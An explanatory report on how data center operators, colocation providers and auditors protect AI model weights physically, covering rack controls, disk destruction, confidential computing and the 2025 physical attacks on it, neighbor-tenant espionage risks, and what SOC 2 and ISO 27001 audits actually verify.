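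Google Cloud requires two people to approve some sensitive actions on its systems, but none of the three operators describes a two-person rule for physical work in the data hall. Google does plan for attackers who already have legitimate access to the server floor, and Google Cloud's *How Google protects the physical-to-logical space in a data center* describes additional defenses for the racks and machines.

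## The data hall, the rack and the disk

A technician allowed into the data hall can reach machines that hold customers' data, so the operator has to control which racks the technician can open and what leaves the room. Encrypting the drives also protects the data, because a thief can't read an encrypted drive without the key.

### Cameras, rack locks and exit screening

Microsoft films the front and back of every rack. AWS films the entrances to its server rooms but doesn't mention cameras at each rack in its public descriptions. If a drive goes missing, a rack camera can show who took it, while a door camera shows only who was in the room. AWS also has electronic intrusion detection inside the hall, and Google Cloud lists laser-based sensors among the defenses for its server floors.

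Microsoft locks its server racks, while AWS does not mention rack locks. Suitable products are easy to find. Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication, lists locks that work with the building's badge system, locks that scan a fingerprint, and software that flags a rack opened at an unusual hour. If a drive went missing, the lock's records could narrow the search from everyone who may enter the hall to the few who opened that rack.

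Microsoft screens people for metal on the way out, which can catch someone carrying a drive. Google also uses metal detection to stop equipment from leaving the floor without permission. AWS's published list of controls doesn't include metal screening.

AWS says its servers can warn employees about attempts to remove data, and that a breach automatically disables the server. AWS doesn't explain what counts as an attempt or a breach, so customers can't tell whether this covers a technician pulling out a drive.

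### Within arm's length of a machine

Google has published a more detailed account of how it protects machines from someone standing next to them. The paper, last updated in May 2024, covers the "physical-to-logical space", which Google Cloud defines as the space between arm's length from a machine in a rack and the machine's runtime environment, where its programs run. Doors and guards protect the area outside this space, while logins and software permissions protect the programs. Google compares the space to the area around a phone, which its owner wouldn't hand to a stranger even when it is locked.

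Google's scenarios include failed or missing controls as well as insiders who are allowed on the floor. In a conventional hall with open racks, such an insider could quickly take removable storage or plug in a USB stick carrying malware. Google also considers an attacker who has defeated the rack's physical protections and targets user data or a sensitive process on a running machine.

The first group of controls, hardware hardening, limits what such a person can do with physical access to the equipment. Google removes or disables exposed ports and locks the rest through firmware, the low-level software built into a device. Sensors detect tampering with storage media. Where the hardware supports it, a device must also prove its identity before joining the running system, a check called attestation that helps keep out unauthorized parts.

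Google also puts racks in secure enclosures that can set off an alarm, but only "in certain scenarios". It doesn't specify the scenarios, so a customer can't assume that its machines are enclosed. Google's announcement of the paper listed task-based access control, which lets people open an enclosure only if they have a valid, time-limited business reason. Where Google applies this control, permission to enter the hall does not include permission to open every rack. The May 2024 text does not list it as a separate control.

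The second group of controls generates alerts about login attempts, newly inserted devices and signs of tampering with an enclosure. Many of these alerts come from a baseboard management controller, a small computer built into a server to monitor it. Alerts are unreliable if someone has altered the software that sends them, so some machines have a hardware root of trust, a component that lets the controller prove it started up securely. Google designs its own security chip, Titan, to serve as the root of trust.

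The last group, which Google calls system self-defense, combines the reports to pick out a few high-risk events, such as a rack door alarm along with a signal that someone has opened a machine's case. The affected programs can then immediately shut down sensitive services and wipe sensitive data. The network can cut off the rack, and the work can move to other machines or another data center.

In the example building, where guards are five minutes away, an alarm at the rack came too late because the intruder needed only one more minute. Software that automatically wipes a machine within seconds could still act in time, and it would work even if the intruder could overpower the guards.

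Such a drastic response needs a very low rate of false alarms. If technicians at a site with 100,000 machines opened each one once a year, they would open about 274 a day. If 1 percent of those openings wrongly triggered the response, the system would shut down nearly three healthy machines every day. This is probably one reason Google looks for combinations of signals.

A technician with a genuine repair order is a harder case, because the repair may require opening both the rack and the machine. An alarm would be useless if it sounded during every repair, but if it never sounded during repairs, a dishonest technician would go undetected. An operator could avoid this problem by moving all work off a machine and wiping its memory before anyone opens it. Google's system can move work elsewhere, but the paper doesn't say whether this happens before routine repairs.

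Google's description doesn't support its conclusion that an attacker who gets physical access to a machine "can't extract any data." The defense works only if the sensors detect the attacker and the response finishes before the attacker extracts data, and Google gives neither a detection rate nor a response time.

### From failed disk to destroyed disk

A broken drive may still hold readable data. Suppose a hard drive fails in one of Microsoft's servers.

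Under Microsoft's asset management rules, staff give each drive a unique tag when it arrives and record its owner. The system's owner must authorize a drive's removal before a technician takes it out, and staff track the removal with a ticket. Two members of the data center operations team must be present to supervise before the drive can leave the secured space, and authorized staff then stay with it until it is destroyed. This resembles a two-person rule, but it starts only when the drive leaves the secured area, so one technician may still handle the drive alone inside the hall, in view of the cameras.

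Microsoft destroys failed drives on the data center campus, according to a third-party copy of Microsoft's guidance on storage devices. The guidance uses three categories from NIST's standard on erasing media, SP 800-88:

| Category | What staff do | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite the data or reset the device with ordinary commands | Simple recovery tools |
| Purge | Use stronger physical or logical techniques | State-of-the-art laboratory recovery |
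| Destroy | Make the device permanently unusable | State-of-the-art laboratory recovery |

A dead drive may not accept the commands needed to overwrite it. Staff can instead put it in a degausser, which scrambles the data on a magnetic disk with a strong magnetic field. That doesn't work on solid-state drives, which store data in chips, so Microsoft has machines that punch pins through them. Staff record each destruction.

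Microsoft's public statements differ on where a failed drive ends up. On one page, Microsoft says that it erases or destroys a failed drive before returning it to the manufacturer for replacement or repair, so some intact drives presumably leave the data center. Its asset management rules also mention an outside destruction contractor and require on-site destruction only for some equipment. These statements may apply to different drives, but a developer storing model weights would be wise to require on-site destruction in its contract.

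AWS states a clearer rule, under which no electronic storage media may leave its data centers until the company has physically destroyed or sanitized them. The rule matters because AWS sends retired racks to regional hubs, where Amazon tests and repairs used components. Depending on the audit program, outside auditors may test how AWS disposes of media, so the evidence for this part of its physical security can go beyond the company's own statements.

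Even a careful process will lose some drives at this scale. If a site has 100,000 drives and 1.5 percent fail each year, staff handle 1,500 failed drives a year, about four a day. If they handle 99.9 percent of them correctly, one or two go missing every year. Encryption makes such a loss much less serious.

### Erasing a disk by deleting its key

For nearly two decades, Google erased retired disks by overwriting them. According to Google's May 2024 description, staff filled each disk with zeros, checked that nothing remained, and crushed or shredded any disk they could not erase. *The future of media sanitization at Google* (Pescitelli, 2025) announced that the company would start moving to cryptographic erasure in November 2025. Google already encrypts the data on its disks, so it can make a disk unreadable by deleting the keys.

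Pescitelli, Google's director of data center information security, says modern drives are too large and complex to overwrite. Filling a 30-terabyte drive with zeros at 250 megabytes per second, for example, takes about 33 hours. Deleting the encryption key, a method NIST accepts, is much faster. It also works on a failed drive if the key is stored elsewhere.

The drawback is that deleting a key is harder to check than shredding a disk, because the data is protected only if no copy of the key survives. Google says it uses independent mechanisms to verify that the keys are gone. It also wants to destroy fewer drives and reuse more, partly for environmental reasons, so more disks that once held customer data will stay intact. Ordinary customers probably lose little from this change. A developer worried about a foreign intelligence service might still want its drives shredded after Google deletes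 the keys, in case someone copied a key earlier.

When a customer deletes data, the disks that held it usually stay in service rather than being erased as retired disks are. Google generally takes about two months to remove the data from its active systems and up to about six months to clear it from backups, though it can make the data unreadable sooner by deleting an encryption key. An old copy of a developer's model weights may therefore remain on some disks for a time after the developer deletes it.

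### Data at rest and data in use

Encryption at rest means encrypting data before it reaches the disk and keeping the key somewhere else. Google does this by default and manages the keys through a central service. The encryption also protects against malicious firmware in the disk, because the disk receives only encrypted data.

Stealing a whole server shouldn't help much either. Each Google server has its own cryptographic identity, which the company can revoke, and only machines running approved software can get the credentials to communicate on Google's production network. A stolen server should therefore be unable to request the keys to its own disks.

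A running server has to decrypt data to work with it. An AI model uses its weights every time it produces an answer, so the server normally keeps them in memory for as long as it runs the model. Disk encryption does not protect that copy. After describing Google's encryption at rest, ServeTheHome, a site about server hardware, wrote that people with access to the machines have no direct access to the data on them. That is a fair conclusion about the disks but not about the memory.

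Google encrypts most traffic between cloud workloads but exempts some high-performance workloads if the traffic stays within the data center's physical security. AWS says it automatically encrypts all traffic on its global network before it travels between its secured facilities, and it offers further layers of encryption. Training a large model involves a great deal of fast traffic between machines, which could plausibly fall under Google's exemption and so be protected only by the data center's physical security.

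### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect data in use. The processor creates a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of memory that the rest of the machine's software can't read, even if the cloud company controls that software. Many designs also encrypt this memory. The processor can also sign a report on its hardware and software, which customers can check before they send data. This is called remote attestation. Nvidia extended confidential computing to its AI chips with the Hopper generation, and customers can use it without changing their AI programs. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that scarce documentation makes the system hard for outside researchers to analyze.

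The protection is deliberately limited. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's version, explains that the customer doesn't have to trust whoever runs the software but does have to trust whoever keeps the hardware. These are usually the same cloud company. The design still protects against hackers and dishonest administrators who work remotely. But threat models for confidential computing, which set out the attacks a design is supposed to withstand, have always excluded physical attacks, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment.

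Commercial threat models for AI chips also exclude physical attacks, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI models from the most capable states. Data is unencrypted in the chips' cores and memory during computation, and the draft calls for tamper protection there in future hardware.

### Physical attacks disclosed in 2025

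Academic researchers disclosed three physical attacks on confidential computing in 2025, and all of them were cheap.

| Attack | Systems affected | Outcome | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Servers with older DDR4 memory | Defeated confidentiality or attestation | $50 to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Servers with older DDR4 memory | Defeated confidentiality or attestation | $50 to $1,000 |
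| TEE.fail | Current Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Extracted secret keys and broke attestation for Nvidia's AI chips | About $1,000 |

Keysight gives a single cost range for the first two, and the figure for TEE.fail comes from Unmitigated Risk, a personal blog. TEE.fail matters most for AI because Nvidia's protection relies on the Intel or AMD processor in the same server, as SecurityWeek reported.

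The chip makers did not treat these attacks as failures of their products. AMD said it had no plans to mitigate them because physical attacks are outside the scope of its design, according to The Hacker News (2025). Intel said in a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), that its position on such attacks had not changed. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive. As of October 2025, there was no evidence that anyone had used the TEE.fail attack outside research.

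A well-guarded hall makes all three attacks much harder, since the attacker has to reach the machine. But the hall's guards can't stop an attacker from using extracted attestation keys to pass off a machine in their own possession as one in a secure data center. A developer that released its weights to any machine with a valid attestation report might then send them to the attacker.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organization managing a machine issue a certificate for its processor. A customer could then check that the processor named in the attestation report belongs to, say, a particular cloud company. In tests on Intel processors, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel and AMD have similar schemes, but each company's scheme works only with its own processors, and AMD's is mainly for cloud providers.

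Such a certificate shows who manages the machine but not how well they guard it. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organization's own machines and makes the organization responsible for keeping them away. The organization must also revoke the certificate when a machine is sold or retired, so it needs an accurate inventory. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

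### How much still depends on the building

Encryption makes it much harder to steal data by taking a drive. A thief only has to get an unencrypted drive out of the building, but with an encrypted one the thief also needs the key, or has to tamper with a running machine. That takes more skill and gives cameras, sensors and colleagues a chance to detect the theft. An operator with well-protected keys can therefore worry less about a missing disk.

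A developer still has to worry about who can get near a running server, because chip makers leave protection against physical attacks to whoever guards the building. If a fence, a door or a background check fails, that failure can expose weights in use. Before placing weights in a hall, the developer could ask the operator whether anyone may open a machine while the weights are in its memory, and whether a second person must be present.

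## Cages, private suites and shared spaces in colocation buildings

In a colocation building, the landlord's technicians and other tenants' staff may have good reasons to be near a developer's servers. How near they can get depends largely on what the developer rents, which can be anything from one locked cabinet to a whole building.

### From a locked cabinet to a whole building

The table shows the usual arrangement for each form of separation, though contracts vary. The meet-me room is where tenants' networks connect to one another and to outside carriers.

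| Form | What the tenant has to itself | What it still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Locked cabinet | The inside of the cabinet | The data hall and its aisles, cable paths, power, cooling, corridors, loading dock, meet-me room, landlord's technicians |
| Cage | Its racks and the floor around them | The hall outside the mesh, cable paths, power, cooling, corridors, loading dock, meet-me room, landlord's technicians |
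| Private suite | A walled room | Cable paths outside the room, power and cooling plant, corridors, loading dock, meet-me room, landlord's technicians |
| Whole building | Everything inside the outer walls | Often the landlord's technicians and, on a campus, the gate and the incoming power and data lines |

A locked cabinet stops strangers from touching a tenant's machines, but they can still enter the aisle. Equinix, which runs more than 240 data centers, describes steel cabinets with locks on the front and rear doors in *Secure Cabinet*. It films the entrances and aisles of its shared halls. On request, it can fit a camera at the top of a cabinet to film anyone who opens it, according to Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments*. Tenants in shared space can't install their own electronic locks, so their best option is Equinix's card-and-PIN reader.

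A cage adds a locked door and some private floor space. Most Equinix cages have steel mesh walls with 2-inch (50 mm) openings and wire 0.15 inches (3.75 mm) thick, according to Equinix's *Private Cages*. Some have solid walls, which also stop neighbors from seeing in. Equinix doesn't state how long the mesh would hold against someone with tools, although the timing condition depends on that figure.

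A cage's height also matters, because many data halls have open space below a raised floor and above a false ceiling. HPE's *Service Description*, which covers space at the colocation provider Digital Realty, lists one cage that runs from raised floor to false ceiling and another that runs from slab to slab, which closes off those spaces as well. A buyer should also check that the cage is private, since Digital Realty's *Cages* lists both private and "shared area" cages.

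A private suite has ordinary walls and its own entrance. Digital Realty's *SOC 2 Report*, an outside auditor's report on 18 German sites in 2023, describes suites with a badge reader, a biometric reader or both. The landlord's security, engineering and site management staff can use master keys in an emergency, and using one to bypass a reader triggers an alert in the security system.

Leasing the whole building removes the other tenants and lets the remaining one insist on approving everyone who enters. But if the landlord still runs the power and cooling, its engineers and their contractors will need to come in. The tenant may also have to provide guards and cameras that a shared building would have included, so a carelessly run single-tenant building could be less secure than a well-run suite.

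### Who can walk through the building

Equinix requires visitors and its own staff to use at least two forms of authentication, such as a biometric and a proximity card, according to its *Platform Security*. First-time visitors show government identification and register a biometric. Guards may search bags where the law allows.

These checks confirm a person's identity, but the tenant decides who is allowed in. Each tenant's administrator can give people unescorted access, let them bring guests, and let them take equipment out without a removal ticket. Digital Realty's tenants also manage their own access lists.

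Even when the rules require an escort, the landlord may not be the one watching the visitor. At Digital Realty's German sites, an authorized representative of the customer may serve as the escort, so a dishonest tenant could supply both the visitor and the escort. EdgeConneX, another large provider, lets customers enter its meet-me rooms only with an escort that the company arranges. It also disables the PIN of anyone who skips an access reader on the way through the building.

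A neighboring tenant's technician may therefore pass the gate, the entrance and the hall door legitimately. The first alarm comes only when the technician tries to enter another tenant's cage, which is too late if the guards are five minutes away, as in the example building. A tenant in a shared hall therefore needs guards who are much closer or a cage that takes much longer to break into.

Old permissions are another weakness. Equinix deactivates a person's access after a year without a visit, according to its *Entering and Exiting an IBX*. If a tenant forgets to remove a former contractor, that person could keep access for much longer than at Microsoft's own data centers, where the company reviews access every quarter.

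A tenant can buy stronger controls for a private cage. Equinix offers a two-person rule, which requires two people with access to present their credentials within a set time before the door opens. The rule controls entry, so it does not by itself stop one person from leaving the other alone inside. A tenant can also add a credential reader that people must use to get out, and more cameras to watch the racks.

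The tenant can replace Equinix's access devices with its own. Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency, which is reasonable because a fire in one cage threatens every tenant. It also runs periodic intrusion tests at its sites without warning the local staff, but its description of these tests doesn't include the results.

### Technicians for hire

Many tenants don't keep staff at the building, so landlords rent out technicians. Equinix calls this service Smart Hands. According to Equinix's *FAQs*, its technicians can install, move or replace equipment inside a tenant's cage, restart machines, carry equipment to and from the loading dock, and swap backup tapes on a schedule. Digital Realty offers a similar service called remote hands.

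Equinix's contract limits Smart Hands technicians to visual and physical work on hardware, without access to customers' data. This limit is harder to maintain in practice, because a technician who swaps a backup tape is holding the customer's data. Encryption can protect data on the tape, but it does less to protect model weights in a running server's memory.

A developer could allow only its own employees to work on machines that hold weights. That would be expensive at a distant site, and repairs would take longer, but it would let the developer apply its own background checks to everyone who touches the machines.

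### What the landlord owes the tenant

Equinix's agreement for US state and local customers divides the duties in unusual detail. Commercial customers may negotiate different terms.

| Matter | Equinix | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Monitors every entrance and exit | Follows the building's rules |
| Access list | Controls physical access | Keeps the list current and is liable for what its people do |
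| Cage or cabinet | Reports actual or attempted unauthorized access | Chooses whether to buy extra protection |
| Servers and network traffic | Does not monitor them | Monitors them |
| Equipment left after the contract ends | May remove it and eventually sell it | Must take it away on time |

CoreSite's *How Colocation Supports Compliance in Hybrid IT* describes much the same split, with the provider responsible for the facility and the customer for the systems and data inside it. An auditor's approval of the provider therefore doesn't cover the customer's systems and data, and the customer's own audit may leave out the facility.

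The reporting deadlines in Equinix's agreement suit customers who worry mainly about outages. Equinix promises to report a service-affecting incident within 30 minutes of discovering it, but has up to 24 hours to report a break-in at a cage. Both deadlines can slip if circumstances make them impractical. A day's delay may be tolerable when a thief has taken a server, since the tenant will probably notice it has gone offline. The same delay is much worse if someone has copied the weights and left the server running. A developer would need its own alarms that alert its security team directly.

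The agreement also shifts most of the financial risk to the tenant. Equinix provides its services "as is" and does not guarantee complete security. It limits its liability for a Smart Hands job to the fee for that job, so a developer might be entitled only to that fee even if a technician's mistake exposed a model worth billions of dollars. The tenant keeps its rights under fraud laws.

An AI company that can't pay its colocation provider could lose control of drives that still hold its weights. If a tenant doesn't pay within ten days of a notice, Equinix may deny it entry or stop it from removing its equipment. After a contract ends, Equinix may sell abandoned equipment with 30 days' notice and keep the proceeds. Encryption would help if the company could delete the keys remotely.

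### Why AI developers end up in other companies' buildings

Developers that rent computing power from a cloud company may not know who owns the building that houses the servers. Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication, reported several years ago that AWS and other large cloud companies used large parts of shared colocation sites to fill gaps in their coverage. Google also keeps some servers in other companies' buildings.

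The developer may then have a contract with the cloud company but not with the landlord. Equinix's agreement gives rights only to Equinix and its customer, so Equinix would report a break-in to the cloud company. The developer would hear about it promptly only if its contract with the cloud company required that.

Landlords have commercial and security reasons to keep tenants' names private, so it is hard to find out which AI developers share buildings. Equinix's *Large Footprint Colocation* advertises AI-ready space that fills entire suites and data halls, but does not name any AI developer that rents it.

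The AI campus that G42 is leading in Abu Dhabi is better documented. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) discusses the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, announced in May 2025, that could place frontier AI clusters in the Gulf. The campus's first phase, Stargate UAE, is a single cluster, so other users probably don't share its halls, though they may occupy later parts of the campus.

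A developer building a training cluster anywhere near 200 megawatts will usually need whole halls or buildings, so it is unlikely to use a shared hall. Equinix gives the example of a ten-cabinet cage with a power limit of 45 kilovolt-amperes, or roughly 45 kilowatts. The first 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE could power about 4,400 of those cages.

Running a copy of a finished model takes far fewer machines than training it did, and Brookings notes that putting those machines near users can make responses faster. Developers therefore have a reason to spread copies across many cities, where rented space may be the quickest option. A copy in a small cage contains the same weights as one on a dedicated campus, so a thief would not need to attack the campus.

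### Could an adversary rent the space next door?

Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that a Chinese company could get close to an American developer's servers by becoming a tenant in the same building. Shah is a former national security official at the US Commerce Department, and Feldman has worked as an AI engineer for several federal agencies. Their essay appeared in September 2026 in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security.

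Shah and Feldman's argument starts from the value of model weights to foreign governments. Colocation tenants rely on their neighbors being unable to reach their racks, but contractors constantly come in to replace servers. Shah and Feldman think a tenant or technician with regular access could get past basic safeguards and plant surveillance equipment or tamper with hardware. They consider the risk greater overseas, especially in Southeast Asia, where American and Chinese companies are competing for scarce space and landlords rarely disclose who else is in the building.

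The authors also put colocation at more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and about a fifth of global computing capacity. These figures are hard to confirm, and they probably describe different groups of buildings. If they described the same group, the average site outside colocation would have at least 36 times the capacity of the average colocation site:

(0.80 ÷ 0.10) ÷ (0.20 ÷ 0.90) = 36

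That is conceivable, given the size of hyperscalers' campuses. But "public" more likely means that a data center sells space to outside customers, which would make colocation dominant almost by definition. The capacity figure is more useful, but it doesn't show how much frontier AI runs beside other tenants. Depending on how capacity was counted, the figure could include entire buildings that colocation companies lease to a single customer.

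The size of training installations is therefore a good reason not to worry that an American company could be training its best model one rack away from a Chinese tenant. There is more reason to worry about the smaller installations that run finished models.

Another reply is that landlords log and escort visitors. Logs would help investigators but wouldn't stop an intruder, though a camera might deter someone from forcing a cage. Tenants' regular staff often don't need escorts. These measures therefore work best against an outsider on a short visit and worst against a patient tenant who has rented space for years.

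Shah and Feldman don't consider how hard it might be to rent space beside a particular target. Under its agreement, Equinix decides where each tenant goes, and its policy is not to reveal where customers' cages are. A spy could therefore rent space in the right building and end up several halls away from the target. The same secrecy makes it harder for developers to follow Shah and Feldman's advice to find out who their neighbors are. A landlord could resolve this by checking tenants itself or by promising a developer that no company from certain countries will share the developer's hall.

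The essay also cites flaws in virtualization software, which lets several customers share one server. These flaws matter in the cloud, but a colocation tenant with its own machines doesn't share a server with the company in the next cage. The tenants may still depend on the same building management and cooling systems, so part of the essay's argument about digital risks still applies.

Walls and cages offer little protection against the host country's government. Brookings points out that local law may allow a government to compel companies to disclose data or change their operations. A developer renting space overseas may therefore need to worry about the landlord's legal position as much as about the other tenants.

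US rules leave much of this to private contracts. Shah and Feldman consider a January 2025 US rule on storing weights effectively dead, and report that in early 2026 the government shelved a draft measure against Chinese equipment in American data centers. In June 2026, the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* that the Commerce Department had not issued draft supply chain rules specifically for data centers. It was unclear whether the department still planned to.

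### Chinese carriers in American data centers

Shah and Feldman report no theft by a neighboring tenant, and none is documented in the cases that came to light in 2025 and 2026. The closest case involves three Chinese state-owned telecommunications companies that kept a presence in American data centers after regulators restricted their business.

The Federal Communications Commission denied or revoked the US service licenses of China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom between 2019 and 2022. The licenses covered telecommunications services, so these decisions didn't force the companies to remove their hardware. Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026) reports that the companies kept equipment, data center space and connections to other networks. Its source is *Stranger Pings* (2026), a bipartisan investigation that the House Select Committee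 on China published in August.

The buildings were probably shared, because carriers rent space in data centers largely to connect with other networks there. The case shows that a company the government considers a security risk can remain a tenant for years, which supports an important step in Shah and Feldman's argument.

The House report on Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that the US attributes to China, doesn't show that a tenant can get into a neighbor's cage. The committee used subpoenaed company records, sworn interviews, routing data and network scans, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup*. One carrier's network appeared on routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, but this is not evidence of tampering with racks. Beijing disputes the report.

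Scott (2026) reported in *Banned Chinese Telecoms Still Hold Data Center Footholds, Prompting $1M-A-Day Penalty Bill* that Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, said frontier AI labs and data center owners had raised concerns with him about the case. Harrigan's bill would bar high-risk carriers from owning or operating US data centers and from selling cloud services to American customers. Violators, including affiliates and American business partners, could face fines of $1 million a day. The bill is unlikely to pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Even if it becomes law, landlords would have to find out who is behind a prospective tenant, because a spy service could rent a cage through a company with no obvious link to any carrier.

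## What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits verify

Most customers can't inspect a data center themselves, so they rely on outside auditors. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm tests the safeguards, called controls, that an operator claims to have, such as a yearly review of who holds a badge. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certification body checks whether a company follows it.

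### How a SOC 2 examination works

System and Organization Controls (SOC) is a family of reports defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a SOC 2 report, the operator describes its service and lists its controls. An accounting firm judges the controls against the institute's trust services criteria, which set general goals. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the operator may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

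SOC 2's criterion for physical access, CC6.4, requires an operator to restrict access to its facilities and protected information "to authorized personnel to meet the entity's objectives." It doesn't specify how high a fence must be or how often to review access, so an operator that reviews access once a year can pass as easily as Microsoft, which does so every quarter. Payment card rules and US government cloud rules are more prescriptive.

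Operators also set the objectives. In the SOC 2 report on its 18 German sites, Digital Realty commits to "commercially reasonable industry standards" of physical security, and its auditor found that it kept its commitments. This finding doesn't establish whether such security could keep a foreign intelligence service away from model weights.

An operator can leave out SOC 2 criteria that don't apply to its service. Telehouse (2026), a colocation provider in London, doesn't destroy tenants' equipment, so it omits CC6.5, which covers making data unreadable before equipment loses its protection. Digital Realty includes CC6.5 but omits CC6.7, which covers moving and removing information. Both choices are reasonable for a colocation provider, but a tenant can't assume that two SOC 2 reports cover the same criteria.

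A Type 1 report covers a single date. The accounting firm BDO concluded that Telehouse's controls were suitably designed as of February 28, 2026, but did not test whether they worked in practice. New services often start with a Type 1 report because they have no track record to test. AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, has a Type 1 report, according to heise online's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud receives first compliance certifications*.

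For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively throughout a set period. The latest one announced in AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. According to AWS's *SOC* page, the company issues SOC 2 reports twice a year, about nine or ten weeks after each period ends. The newest evidence is therefore almost eight months old just before the next report comes out in late November. AWS publishes a monthly letter to cover the gap, but such letters normally contain the company's own assurance, not the auditor's.

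### What the auditor does at a data center

Operators have plenty of time to prepare for an announced audit, so auditors probably see a site at its best. The University of Southern California, for example, hired a firm in January 2024 to assess whether its colocation service was ready for a Type 1 audit, according to USC ITS's *SOC2 Certification* (2025). Staff fixed gaps before the formal audit, which took four days that December, and the report came out in March 2025.

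Schellman, the firm that examined Digital Realty, questioned staff, watched procedures and inspected records. Its auditors observed the access systems at each of the 18 sites. They sampled the records of access approvals and removals. The table shows five of the seven controls that Schellman tested under CC6.4.

| Digital Realty's control | Schellman's test | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Two-factor entry, badges, visitor logs and escorts as needed | Observed the access systems at each site | Whether an intruder could get past them |
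| The relevant person approves each access request | Inspected requests for a sample of people who had received access | Whether each person needed the access |
| At least yearly review of employees and contractors who can enter customer suites | Inspected the latest reviews | Whether tenants' own staff still need access |
| Removal of access within one business day of notice that a worker has left | Compared termination tickets, removal tickets and access lists for a sample of leavers | How long the notice took to arrive |
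| Cameras along the perimeter and inside | Observed the cameras | Whether guards would notice an intruder in time |

The control for departing workers shows how much depends on wording, because its deadline runs from the personnel department's notice rather than the worker's departure. If a technician leaves on Monday and the department sends notice on Friday, the technician's badge may work all week. The operator still passes if it cancels the badge by the next business day after the notice.

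Schellman recorded "No exceptions noted" for all seven controls. An exception is a case where a control did not work as described. For example, if one of 25 sampled departed workers had kept a working badge for nine days after leaving, Schellman would have reported it next to the test. It could still have given a favorable opinion if it considered the failure minor or thought other controls made up for it.

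Customers should therefore read the test results and the operator's explanation of any exception, as well as the auditor's opinion. Microsoft puts these explanations toward the end of Azure's report. Digital Realty's auditor does not check that company's explanations. A public SOC 3 summary includes the auditor's opinion but not the detailed tests, so it can't replace the full report.

### What a sample can and can't reveal

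Suppose a control fails in a fraction f of cases, and an auditor picks n records at random. The chance of finding at least one failure is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 25 records and a 2 percent failure rate, that is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40 percent.

| True failure rate | 25 records | 60 records | 150 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 78% |
| 2% | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | More than 99% |
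| 10% | 93% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

If 1,000 people leave an operator in a year and it fails to cancel 2 percent of their badges on time, 20 former workers can still get in for a while. An auditor who checks 25 of the 1,000 has about a 60 percent chance of missing all 20. If the auditor finds no late cancellations among the 25, they can rule out only failure rates above about 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

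Schellman doesn't state its sample sizes in the Digital Realty report. To test the disposal of storage media, it inspected one example ticket. If 10 percent of disposals had gone wrong, a randomly chosen ticket would have had a 10 percent chance of revealing the problem.

The formula also applies only if the auditor picks records at random. Schellman sometimes uses professional judgment instead. This helps if it leads the auditor to riskier records, but it makes the odds impossible to calculate.

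Sampling across many sites can hide a problem at one of them. Suppose all 18 sites issue the same number of badges, and 17 of them approve every badge properly. At the last site, managers skip the approval for 36 percent of badges. The overall failure rate is then 2 percent, so a sample of 25 from the combined records would miss the problem about 60 percent of the time. A clean report could badly mislead a developer with weights in that building. The developer could avoid this by asking for a separate sample from the site that holds its weights.

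Sampling is better at catching frequent carelessness than deliberate wrongdoing. If a bribed manager approves one spy among 1,000 new badge holders, a sample of 25 has a 2.5 percent chance of including the spy. Even if it did, the auditor would see a properly completed request approved by the right manager.

### How an ISO 27001 certificate works

ISO 27001 applies to a company's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to find and deal with security risks. The company assesses its risks, chooses controls to reduce them, and checks its choices against a list in Annex A of the standard. In the 2022 edition, section 7 of the annex contains 14 physical controls, including security perimeters, entry, monitoring, cabling and equipment disposal. Older documents put physical security under A.11, the heading Microsoft uses for an Azure audit from November 2024.

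The company records its choice of controls in a statement of applicability. Equinix's statement (2023) has columns for whether each control was selected, the reason for including or excluding it, and the evidence that it is in place. Much of that evidence consists of policies, manuals and an employee handbook. These documents describe what staff should do, so the certification body also has to check whether staff follow them.

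An ISO 27001 certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. Equinix's current certificate, issued by Schellman (2025), expires on December 30, 2026. It covers colocation and Smart Hands, the company's technicians for hire, and refers to version 5.0 of the statement of applicability, which lists the controls Equinix included and excluded. A customer with only the certificate can't tell which controls were excluded, and the statement doesn't contain the auditor's test results.

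A SOC 2 Type 2 report is more useful to a customer who wants to know about a specific physical control, such as the lock on a particular door. An ISO 27001 certificate is better evidence that the company has a routine for finding and fixing weaknesses.

### Which buildings an audit covers

An audit report may cover only some of a company's buildings. Telehouse's report covers four buildings on its Docklands campus in London and a separate South Campus. Digital Realty excludes its joint ventures unless its report states otherwise, and advises customers to confirm which data center serves them. Equinix's certificate lists its sites on pages 2 to 29. Certification bodies may visit only a sample of a large company's sites, so an auditor may not have visited every listed building recently.

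AWS adds new regions to its SOC reports at the next available review cycle, so a region can operate for months before a report covers it. This delay is a particular problem for AI companies, which are expanding quickly. A developer that needs computing power quickly might move its model weights into a new region before a report covers it.

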